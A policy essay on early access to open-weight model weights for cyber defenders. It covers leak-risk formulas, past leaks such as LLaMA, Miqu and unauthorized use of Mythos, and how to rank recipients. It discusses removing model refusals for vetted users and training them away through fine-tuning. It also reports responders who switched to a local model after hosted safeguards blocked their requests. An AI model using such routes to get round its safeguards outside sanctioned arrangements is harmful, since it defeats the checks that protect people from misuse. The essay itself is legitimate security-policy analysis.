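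Developers themselves may not have reached the higher security levels. A specialist estimated in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, according to the newsletter AI Lab Watch. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND called one of the biggest risks at that level, and each recipient that holds a copy of the weights adds its own insiders.

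An open-weight model is easier to protect in one respect, because the recipient only has to protect it until publication. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model, but a planned release reveals those too.

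A government that can download the model in a month has less reason to attempt its most expensive kind of theft, so requiring SL5 would be excessive even if anyone could meet it. SL3 is a more reasonable minimum, since criminals and insiders could profit from a few weeks with the model before defenders install their fixes. This reasoning assumes that the developer will definitely publish the weights. If the developer wants to be able to change its mind, as Thinking Machines does, a leak would take away that choice.

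### Does anyone need the weights early?

Every recipient can download the weights when the window closes, so an early copy is justified only for work that can't wait a few weeks and that the recipient can't do with any other form of access.

Operators that keep their control systems off the internet may need the weights, because staff inside those networks can't reach a hosted model. But an engineer can often use a hosted model in a connected laboratory to search the same software for flaws, then carry the fix back. The equipment's maker can also search the software once and send the findings to every customer.

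That won't work if the weakness comes from how the operator has set up its network and nobody can reproduce the setup elsewhere. Even then, the operator would have to install the chips and get the model running before the window closed. Disconnecting a network also doesn't make it safe for weights, since RAND's list of attack methods includes ways into disconnected networks.

Secret code is a better reason to give a defender the weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes using open-weight models where data can't leave the premises, including for classified and legally privileged material. Hosted use would send that material to the developer. Ordinary commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, because Glasswing partners mostly searched their own code through hosted access.

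When the law bars code from leaving the recipient's site, the developer can bring the model to the code without giving the recipient a usable copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend, among other protections, trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. A developer could install such a machine at the recipient's site, run it offline and remove it when the access period ends. The recipient would have to keep the logs because they would contain the same secret code. RAND judged in mid-2024 that the underlying technology was feasible in the near term but not ready for production, so the developer would need to test it with a model of similar size to the one being shared.

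Defensive fine-tuning has produced useful tools, and Thinking Machines cites two examples. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by tuning its own open-weight models to check content against a written policy.

Neither example shows that defenders need a copy before release. Tinker lets customers choose the training data, the objective and the training procedure while the provider keeps the weights. A recipient needs the weights themselves only if its training data is secret or it wants changes the service can't make. Unlike plain hosted use, hosted fine-tuning lets a recipient train away the model's refusals, so the developer should monitor the adapted versions too.

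The best-documented case for running a model locally comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but their requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

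The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company's systems. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, argued that no leading provider gave legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards. Mishcon de Reya describes a similar problem in authorized security testing, where vendors refuse some tasks even when the tester has a contract and written permission.

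The incident is good evidence for having open-weight models, but it is weak evidence for sharing their weights early, because GLM-5.2 was already public and Hugging Face needed no special access. A developer running an early-access window can also host a version without the refusals for vetted recipients, much as OpenAI did in August with a less restricted model for defenders. The developer gives up little by doing so, because anyone can remove the refusals after publication.

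A responder that uses a hosted model may send live credentials to another company. It can avoid this by cancelling the credentials or removing them from the log before uploading it. It can also run the best published model locally, as Hugging Face did, and lose only whatever extra ability the unreleased model has.

### The least access that does the job

The developer should give each recipient the least access that lets it finish a specific piece of defensive work before release. It should ask the recipient what that work is, then go through the options in this order:

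1. If someone else can search the software, send the recipient the findings, or send them to a service provider that acts for it.
2. If the recipient has to search its own code or systems, give it hosted use, with refusals turned off for the agreed work, a separate login for each person and an expiry date.
3. If a trial shows that the standard model misses flaws that a tuned one would catch, add hosted fine-tuning.
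4. If the law or a disconnected network keeps the material on site, use a secure facility or a sealed machine.
5. Hand over the weights only if none of these will do and the recipient already has the equipment and staff to run the model. The recipient should also meet SL3, or the developer's own level if that is higher, and the developer should be willing to publish the weights that same day, because a leak would have the same effect.

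## Estimating the leak risk each recipient adds

Limiting a recipient's access limits what it can leak, but each added recipient still increases the risk that the model or its findings will get out. Nobody has measured how often recipients of unreleased AI models leak, so a developer has to assume a rate, estimate how leaks at that rate would shorten defenders' head start, and check the rate against past cases. Most of those cases involve closed models or secret software flaws, so they apply to an open-weight release only by analogy.

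### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose recipient i has a probability pᵢ of causing a leak during the window. It gets through the window without one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If recipients are independent, meaning that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that nobody leaks is the product of all these probabilities. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

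P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply the terms for every recipient". If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking in a 30-day window, 10 recipients give a 9.6% chance of at least one leak and 100 recipients give 63%. The 1% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't come from data.

If recipients leak independently and the current list has a chance P of leaking, adding a recipient with leak chance p raises the total by p × (1 − P). At 1% each, the eleventh recipient adds 0.9 percentage points and the 101st adds less than 0.4. The 101st adds less only because at least one of the first 100 will probably leak the weights anyway.

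### The expected head start

The timing of a leak matters as much as its total chance, because a leak on day 2 of a 30-day head start shortens it by four weeks, while a leak on day 29 shortens it by one day. The simplest assumption is a constant daily hazard, meaning that a recipient that hasn't leaked yet is equally likely to leak on any given day. A 1% chance of leaking over 30 days corresponds to a hazard of about 0.0335% a day. The sum of all recipients' hazards is Λ, the hazard for the whole list.

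The chance that nobody has leaked by day t is e^(−Λt), where e is about 2.718. Summing that chance over every moment of a window of W days gives the expected head start:

∫₀ᵂ e^(−Λt) dt = (1 − e^(−ΛW)) / Λ

For 10 recipients, Λ is 0.00335 and the expected head start in a 30-day window is 28.5 days. For 100 recipients, Λ is ten times as large and the expected head start is 18.9 days. The results depend heavily on the assumed rate:

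| Leak chance per recipient over 30 days | Any leak, 10 recipients | Expected head start | Any leak, 100 recipients | Expected head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 29.9 days | 9.5% | 28.5 days |
| 1% | 9.6% | 28.5 days | 63% | 18.9 days |
| 5% | 40% | 23.5 days | 99% | 5.8 days |

A longer window adds little to the expected head start when there are many recipients. With 100 recipients at the same daily hazard, extending the window from 30 to 90 days raises the expected head start from 18.9 to 28.4 days, and no window could raise it above 1/Λ, about 30 days. With 10 recipients, a 90-day window gives an expected head start of 77.7 days. If a rival will publish an equally capable model before the window closes, W is the number of days until the rival's release.

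A careless recipient with a 20% chance of leaking adds as much hazard as 22 careful recipients with a 1% chance each. Including the careless recipient on a list of ten careful ones cuts the expected head start by almost three days.

The formula also gives a rough test for whether to add a typical recipient. Adding an eleventh recipient to a list of ten takes 0.14 days of use, or a little over three hours, from each of the others. Together the ten lose 1.4 days, while the newcomer gains 28.4. Considering only head start, the newcomer is worth adding if a day of its work prevents at least 5% as much harm as a day of an average recipient's work. With a list of 100, the existing recipients together lose 7.9 days and the newcomer gains 18.8, so the threshold rises to 42%.

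All these figures assume that a leak ends the head start for everyone. That is right if someone posts the weights publicly, but too pessimistic for a stolen login, which helps only the people who have it and only until the developer disables it.

### Shared contractors

Recipients often hire the same cloud hosts, security consultants and staffing firms. A dishonest employee or a break-in at one of those contractors can leak the weights from several recipients at once, so the recipients' leak risks can't be treated as independent.

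The formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking, but half of that chance comes from one contractor they all use. The chance of at least one leak is then about 40%, below the 63% that the formula gives, because the formula counts the contractor's risk 100 times.

A developer is likely to underestimate the risk of a leak if it doesn't count the contractors that recipients use. If ten recipients each have a 1% chance of a leak through their own security, the total chance is 9.6%. If all ten also share a contractor with a 10% chance of a leak, the total rises to 18.6%. Removing one recipient barely lowers it, because the other nine still use the contractor. The developer should therefore ask candidates which outside firms will handle the model or its findings, and include each firm once, separately from the recipients, when multiplying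 the chances of no leak.

The risk estimate also needs a term for the developer. The developer's staff and vendors can leak the model even if no defender receives the weights, so their share of the risk is no reason to reject a candidate.

### What a leak costs when publication is already planned

Because the developer was going to publish the weights anyway, the main harm from a leak is that defenders lose the days left before release. If one of the ten recipients in the example leaks the weights, it does so about halfway through the window on average, and defenders lose roughly 15 days. The chance of a leak is 9.6%, so the expected loss is about 1.5 days.

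The harm that leaked weights can do falls to nothing by release day, but recipients' list of unfixed flaws grows as long as they find flaws faster than they fix them. A leaked list also stays useful to attackers after the release, because users can take months to install fixes. Attackers could find many of the same flaws with the published model, but the list saves them from having to search for flaws and sort real ones from false alarms.

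The third loss from a leak is the chance to cancel the release. Tests during the window might show that the model is too dangerous to publish, but cancelling would be useless if the weights had already leaked. Suppose there is a 2% chance that testing would stop the release and an independent 9.6% chance that the weights leak first. Both would happen in about one in 500 releases. That is rare, but the harm would be permanent, so a developer shouldn't average it with the loss of a few days. The developer can avoid most of this risk by finishing its danger tests before any copy of the weights leaves its own computers.

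### Leaked weights

The closest precedent for early access to weights is Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said the company was releasing the model to researchers first and working toward a public release soon. Someone reportedly posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before its public release in August 2022. The leak is only suspected, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* lists a single report of it.

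Nobody has publicly shown who leaked Meta's language model LLaMA. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial license. A week later, a 4chan user posted a link for downloading the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Other users copied it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

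Two US senators wrote to Meta that June, calling the protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had chosen them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). What the leak implies depends heavily on that number. If Meta approved 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance of each one leaking the weights would have made a leak more likely than not. If it approved 20, the leak would suggest very poor vetting or very bad luck.

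In the Mistral case, the developer itself traced the leak to a recipient. A model called Miqu appeared on 4chan in January 2024, and users guessed that it came from Mistral. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from, but the watermark did not prevent the leak.

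Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It still equaled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest published model, in most early user tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. A developer can therefore still lose something valuable if an older model it left with early customers leaks.

Mensch blamed the leak on an enthusiastic employee. A recipient can have excellent defenses against intruders and still employ someone who thinks a model ought to be public. The planned release could weaken this motive, since the weights will be public in a few weeks anyway, but it could also make leaking seem harmless.

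### Unauthorized use of Mythos

The best-known failure of hosted access began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a small group in a private online forum had started using Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped.

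The evidence that the group had access is strong, because its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or had affected its core systems. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and didn't use the model for attacks, but those claims are harder to check.

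*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, wasn't surprised by the leak. He estimated that thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access, and said each addition made a leak more likely. The leak formula supports that reasoning. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from the forum group's success and offered no other evidence.

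The reported route ran through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so this case is little evidence of how well the roughly 50 Glasswing organizations protected their access. It belongs in the developer's term of the leak formula, because shortening the list of recipients would not have closed that route.

Two weeks of unauthorized use would be nearly half of a 30-day window, but no one has reported that the group obtained the weights.

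### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008, Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security firms about flaws shortly before it publishes the patches, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the flaws become public. This gives it a longer record of sharing secret flaws with outside companies than any AI developer has. In 2025, most of MAPP's roughly 100 partners got 24 hours' notice and a smaller group got up to two weeks, according to *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025).

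The program has one proven leak. On March 13, 2012, Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw. Two days later, it learned that someone had published code that used the flaw to crash computers. Microsoft acknowledged that the details appeared to match what it had sent its partners (Wee, 2012, *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020*), and SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. In May, after an investigation, Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies from the program for breaking its confidentiality agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). Because the code became public after the patch, it shortened the time customers had to install the fix.

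In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners in its information-sharing program of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. TechCentral's *Microsoft may revamp bug disclosures after suspected leak* (2021) reports that the program had 81 participants and that Microsoft was considering changing how and when it shared information with some of them. Microsoft did not publicly name the suspected partners, and the leak remains unconfirmed.

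The 2025 case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A researcher had demonstrated a weakness in it at a Berlin hacking contest in May, and Microsoft planned to release a patch on July 8. Hackers were exploiting SharePoint by July 7 and later got around the first patch, ProPublica reported. They breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

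Experts who spoke to The Wire China thought that the timing and the simultaneous attacks by several Chinese groups pointed to a leak. But the attackers could have found the flaw themselves or learned of it some other way. Microsoft investigated its partners, and a spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal (2025).

The case also shows that a law can link recipients' leak risks, just as a shared contractor can. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in Microsoft's program and found that 12 of them also officially contributed to a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of the 12 held a status that requires at least 20 submissions a year. If that ministry passes such reports to hackers, as researchers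 suspect, the 12 companies are closer to one source of risk than to 12 separate ones.

Microsoft kept Chinese partners but now gives them, and any other firm under a mandatory reporting law, only general information six hours before the patches, without the sample code that demonstrates a flaw. Other new partners get 24 hours' notice, experienced ones get five days, and a small invited group helps test the guidance. Candidates must disclose any duty to report flaws to someone else. An open-weight developer can also ask candidates about such duties, since a recipient who has one might leak findings by obeying the law.

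### Two open-source advance-notice lists

Open-source projects face a similar problem and handle it mostly by keeping secrets only briefly. Organizations that package and distribute Linux receive warnings about flaws in their software through a private mailing list, linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days' secrecy, with less than seven preferred.

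Members may tell only the colleagues who need to work on the fix, not the rest of their organization or their customers. A member that leaks information must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak. New members must have a public record, at least a year long, of fixing flaws promptly, because a slow member would add risk without protecting its users any sooner.

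The Xen Project makes software that lets one computer run many separate virtual machines, and many cloud companies depend on it. Its *Security Policy* (2011), as amended to August 2019, normally allows two working weeks between privately warning listed organizations about a flaw and publishing it. More than 70 organizations were on the list at that point. They could tell users only that an issue existed, along with its reference number and planned publication date. They needed permission to install a fix early, since a visible change in a system's behavior can reveal the flaw. If attackers start using a flaw, the project publishes everything immediately.

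News of an early-access window could bring a developer a rush of applications when it has the least time to vet them. During the private period for one Xen flaw in 2014, press coverage drew wide interest, and the security team had to organize its handling of membership applications in a hurry, according to Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014).

The linux-distros records show how often such arrangements hold. At least five of the 139 secret reports that Openwall (2026) lists for January to October 2026 became public ahead of schedule, two of them within about four hours. Openwall doesn't attribute any of the five to a leak by a member. The median time before publication was 6.7 days for the 139 reports. Members handled 69 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 40 in the first half of 2025 (Openwall, 2025).

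One of the five, involving a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, had a different cause. The flaw's discoverer had agreed to keep it secret until May 12. On May 7, before all the patches were ready, an outsider who had noticed a related change in Linux's public code published what the change revealed. The outsider told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Vetting the list more carefully would not have prevented the disclosure.

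AI makes such rediscovery more likely. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote in April that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Coopersmith pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet address software who seemed to agree. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, said different groups now reported the same flaw within days of each other.

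The developer Greg Dahlman objected that ending secrecy wouldn't help repairs catch up with the flaws AI discovers. He is right about an early-access window, when recipients have a model that outsiders don't. Flaws that only the new model can find should stay secret longer than flaws that a public model can also find. Leaking a list of flaws that a public model can find does defenders little harm, because attackers were about to find them anyway.

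### From past cases to a leak rate

These cases show that vetted people leak weights and secrets. They don't establish how often, because developers seldom say how many recipients they had, and access windows that pass without a leak aren't reported. Public cases also overrepresent leaks that are easy to notice, such as an enthusiast posting a download link, and may miss a government quietly copying the weights.

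Microsoft's program allows a crude estimate. If it averaged 90 partners from 2008 to 2025 and gave each a day's notice 12 times a year, partners held secrets for about 18,000 partner-days in total. One proven leak over that period implies a risk of 0.16% per partner for every 30 days of secrecy. Including the two suspected partners from 2021 and one for SharePoint raises the estimate to 0.65%.

Both figures could be far off. Undetected leaks would raise them, and the longer notice that some partners received would lower them. The calculation also assumes that risk grows with each day a partner holds a secret. If it depends on how many secrets a partner receives, the rate is only one proven leak in about 18,000 notices. The 1% assumption is therefore reasonable for a rough plan, but Microsoft's record can't confirm it for AI models, which enthusiasts as well as spies want to obtain.

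A month without leaks from a small group is weak evidence that each recipient adds little risk. If 50 recipients hold the weights for 30 days without a leak, the true rate over that period could still be almost 6% per recipient, because at that rate there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 50 would leak. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 recipients with no leaks, and certainty that none had gone unnoticed.

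The developer can still make useful comparisons between candidates. Lindner's remark about thousands of users suggests counting people instead of organizations. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, a recipient with 100 users has a leak chance of about 1%, and one with 1,000 users has about 9.5%. Asking a large company to name 100 users instead of 1,000 would therefore reduce its risk more than tightening most other terms, perhaps with little loss of defensive work. The developer can raise the estimate for a recipient that relies on outside contractors or has a legal duty to report flaws, and rerun the calculation with rates several times higher and lower. If a candidate belongs on the list at a leak chance of 0.1% but not at 5%, the decision depends on a number nobody knows, and the developer should offer it findings or tighter hosted access first.

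## Ranking candidates, beginning with software makers and security firms

A developer can use the four tests of benefit, leak risk, fairness and capacity to judge one candidate at a time, but thousands of organizations could make a case for early access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, sets out a method for narrowing down the candidates. It recommends "differential access", which means arranging access to AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

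One of their suggestions, much like an early-access window, is that developers could agree to give major software makers 90 days to search their own systems with a new model. But most of the advice assumes that the developer can keep restricting its model, so it applies to an open-weight release only by analogy.

### From a goal to a shortlist

The developer first sets a specific goal. Reducing flaws in open-source software is too vague, because it could justify giving access to almost anyone in the field. If the developer wants to catch flaws while programmers are still writing the code, the candidates are open-source developers and the makers of their tools. If it wants to fix code already in use, the candidates are security researchers and organizations that scan code in bulk. Fixing existing code is the better goal when defenders have a few weeks of early access, because attackers will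 use a newly published model against software that people are already running.

The developer then rejects candidates that fail the baseline criteria. A candidate should have at least moderate security, no history of malicious behavior and no major regulatory violations. It should also monitor its own use of AI and have experience resolving security incidents. Applied literally, the regulatory criterion would rule out Apple, Google and Microsoft, since European regulators have fined all three. A developer would need to limit it to violations that affect security.

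Finally, the developer rates the remaining candidates on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other organizations or essential services depend on the candidate. Maturity is how secure the candidate is and how readily it can put AI to use. The two ratings produce three priority groups:

| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike | First |
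| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many operators of power, water and transport systems | First, with extra support |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent researchers, universities, bug-bounty hunters | Second |

Force multipliers find weaknesses in other people's systems. They are numerous and scattered, which makes them hard to monitor, so Ee and colleagues expect them to be among the first to lose access if a model becomes much more dangerous.

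Ee and colleagues base their method on argument and past cases. They didn't test whether a list drawn up this way prevents more harm than any other list. They also don't weight their criteria or set cut-off scores, so two careful developers could rank the same candidates differently. Weak operators are a top priority but may fail the method's baseline security test. For this reason, Ee and colleagues suggest turning to the equipment makers and security firms that serve those operators.

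For an open-weight developer, a more serious gap is that neither rating accounts for the models a candidate already uses. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services do well on both, but they have had Mythos since April 2026. The developer should therefore ask each candidate what it uses now and rank it by what the new model would add. A mid-sized software maker that no closed program has admitted may deserve to rank above Microsoft.

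### One fix at the source

Software makers rank high because a maker can fix a flaw once for everybody. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's GPT-5.6-Cyber model found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could use the flaw to read or overwrite memory belonging to other parts of the program. OpenAI's researchers confirmed it and reported it to Google, which fixed it. A bank that found the same flaw could have protected its own staff by switching browsers, but other Chrome users would have stayed exposed until Google acted.

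Suppose 10,000 organizations run a product with a serious flaw. If 100 of them get early access to the weights, they may find the flaw and work around it, but the product's maker then has up to 100 reports of the same problem to sort through. If the maker gets access instead, it can write one fix. Even if only half the customers install the fix before the AI developer publishes the weights, 5,000 organizations are protected.

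A maker's fix doesn't reach everyone, however. Makers usually don't write fixes for products they no longer support, though Microsoft did for Windows XP during the 2017 WannaCry attack. Software that an organization wrote for itself has no outside maker. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 memo from the same institute, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give the example of software built for the US government, which they think only the government can repair.

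Some equipment can't be patched even when a fix exists. Hospitals and utilities need many of their systems running all day, and stopping them for every update would itself cause harm. Industrial control systems may also be decades old, and their designers didn't plan for frequent changes.

Faulty settings may be the largest exception. Ee and colleagues reviewed five well-known attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and found configuration mistakes in all of them. In three, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, they found no major software flaw. Colonial had a remote login without multifactor authentication, which no supplier's patch would have corrected. Five hand-picked cases are too few to tell how common the problem is, but operators like Colonial need someone to check their settings as well as their software.

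### Operating-system makers and cloud companies

Operating-system makers can reach billions of devices. Ee and colleagues put the number of active devices at 2.35 billion for Apple and more than 1.4 billion for Microsoft. These companies may also have the most to repair. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of one popular operating system, each of which could help an attacker gain greater control of a computer. A maker that first learned of such flaws on the day the weights came out would have to make hundreds of repairs while attackers searched for the same flaws. An operating-system maker that lacks a comparable model therefore belongs at the top of the list.

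Such a company can do nearly all of this work with hosted access, and a small named team can do it for the whole company. The developer should also leave time to test fixes before releasing the weights, because a mistake in widely used software affects many users. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at banks and airlines around the world. A software maker that rushes out fixes to beat a publication date could do similar damage.

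Unlike most software makers, cloud companies can install fixes themselves on the machines they run. Amazon Web Services has about 30% of the global market for cloud infrastructure, according to Ee and colleagues. When it repairs the software underneath its customers' virtual machines, the customers often don't need to do anything. They are still responsible for their own programs and settings, so giving a cloud company early access to the weights doesn't protect everything in its data centers.

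A cloud company may also ask for the weights early so that it can sell access to the model on release day. That purpose is commercial, so the developer shouldn't count it as a defensive benefit.

### Security vendors

Security vendors usually didn't write the faulty software, but they can protect customers who are waiting for a fix. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives this as a reason for working with them. Once someone has confirmed a flaw, a vendor can add a rule to a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, to block likely attacks before customers have patched. Other vendors watch for signs that attackers are using the flaw, or stop programmers from adding a compromised component to new software. These protections matter most for systems that are hard to patch.

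A security vendor needs the details of a flaw to write a blocking rule, but it often doesn't need the model that found the flaw. The details are enough for the security firms in Microsoft's early-warning program, for example. A vendor has a stronger claim to the model if its staff examine customers' own systems, because they may find custom code and faulty settings that no software maker sees.

OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid approved users from extending their access to customers. But in June 2026 it opened a partner program that lets vendors use its models in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By September its partners were offering more than 35 such products and services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

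Security products built on a model can help defenders who couldn't use it unaided, but they also let more people send it requests. During early access, the developer can let a vendor's staff run the model on customers' systems but have the vendor hold back new products until the weights are public. This limits both the number of users and the vendor's lead over its competitors.

### Open-source maintainers

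Ee and colleagues list Linux beside Apple and Microsoft as a keystone defender. Linux has about 63% of the market for server operating systems, but it isn't one organization. Volunteers and employees of many companies write the kernel, and separate distributors package it for users. Giving Linux early access would mean choosing people from the kernel's security team and from several distributors.

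Smaller projects can be almost as widely used but have only a few maintainers, some of them unpaid, and little capacity to take on new work. By Ee and colleagues' definitions, many of these projects are closer to low-maturity critical actors than to keystone defenders, even though their maintainers may be excellent programmers.

Bug reports already arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. Based on Anthropic's published totals, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day from its scans of open-source code between May 22 and November 2, 2026, while the number of known patches grew by about three a day. The true gap is smaller, because some reports needed no patch.

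Anthropic is only one source of reports. The linux-distros list also handled many more reports in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Maintainers lose time to false alarms too, as Stenberg did with Anthropic's reports on cURL.

Early access to another model could easily add to the workload of a project's two busy volunteers by giving them more findings to check. If 50 other recipients scan the same project, they may report the same flaw 50 times. The model's developer can reduce the load by assigning one organization to each project to collect the findings, remove duplicates, test the rest and propose a patch.

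OpenAI's free scanning service had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April 2026, according to the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Selected maintainers can also get a tool that tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes patches for a person to review. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also founded Patch the Planet to help projects fix the flaws that are found. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had signed up, including cURL, Go and Python.

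These numbers measure participation, and OpenAI hasn't paired them with figures for the time maintainers saved. OpenAI also said its scanning tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for high-severity or critical flaws, but that count isn't limited to open-source projects.

An open-weight developer should let maintainers choose between hosted access and tested patches from a security firm that the developer pays. In either case, the developer should agree with each project on how many reports the project will accept, and send the most serious ones first. Maintainers also need a private place to keep fixes until users can install them.

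### Applications and invitations

A developer can choose recipients itself or let candidates apply. Anthropic invited organizations to join Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. OpenAI takes applications for Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 and now calls Daybreak. Both programs offer hosted use of closed models, so their rules are a guide to early hosted access but not to distributing weights.

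| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The candidate applies and OpenAI decides | Anthropic invites the candidate |
| Main grounds for selection | Identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen wider security | The harm that an attack on the candidate's code could cause |
| Individuals | Adults can apply for the lower tier | The partners are organizations |
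| Size | 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September 2026 | About 50 at launch and about 150 more in June 2026 |

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization fills in a form and uses the verification company Persona to prove that it is a genuine business. OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. Most successful applicants start with Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red, which includes specialized cyber models, requires separate approval and is open only to organizations, with a few exceptions. Individuals applying for Blue must verify their identity and use a physical security key. Buying OpenAI's products doesn't guarantee approval.

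The two companies also justify their choices differently. Anthropic selected partners whose code could lead to a catastrophe if attacked. In April, OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Identity checks fit that promise, but judging how well an applicant can strengthen wider security takes discretion, and OpenAI's published rules set no threshold for it.

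Selection is also much stricter for the most capable tools. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests for advanced and potentially dangerous security work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI released the still newer GPT-6 Cyber in November, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that it would go first to a small number of approved customers.

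Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the fairest comparison is with OpenAI's least restricted models. Trusted Access has approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, but it is more selective about who can use those models.

Applications bring in capable defenders whom the developer has never heard of, but they take time and increase the risk of a leak. If each of 2,000 recipients had a 0.1% chance of a leak in 30 days, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. That may be tolerable when each leak exposes a login that the developer can cancel, but it would be far too high if each recipient held a copy of the weights.

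Inviting defenders is quicker than taking applications, which matters when there is little time before public release, but it favors organizations the developer already knows. A reasonable compromise is to invite the makers of the most widely used software and let others apply for hosted use under published criteria.

### The criticism that large technology firms come first

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that both programs leave out important defenders. They describe Glasswing's launch partners as 12 major technology firms, but Anthropic also gave access to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept that the programs have broad benefits, because so many people use the partners' products, and that OpenAI's is less restrictive. But they write that federal agencies and infrastructure operators "appear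 less involved".

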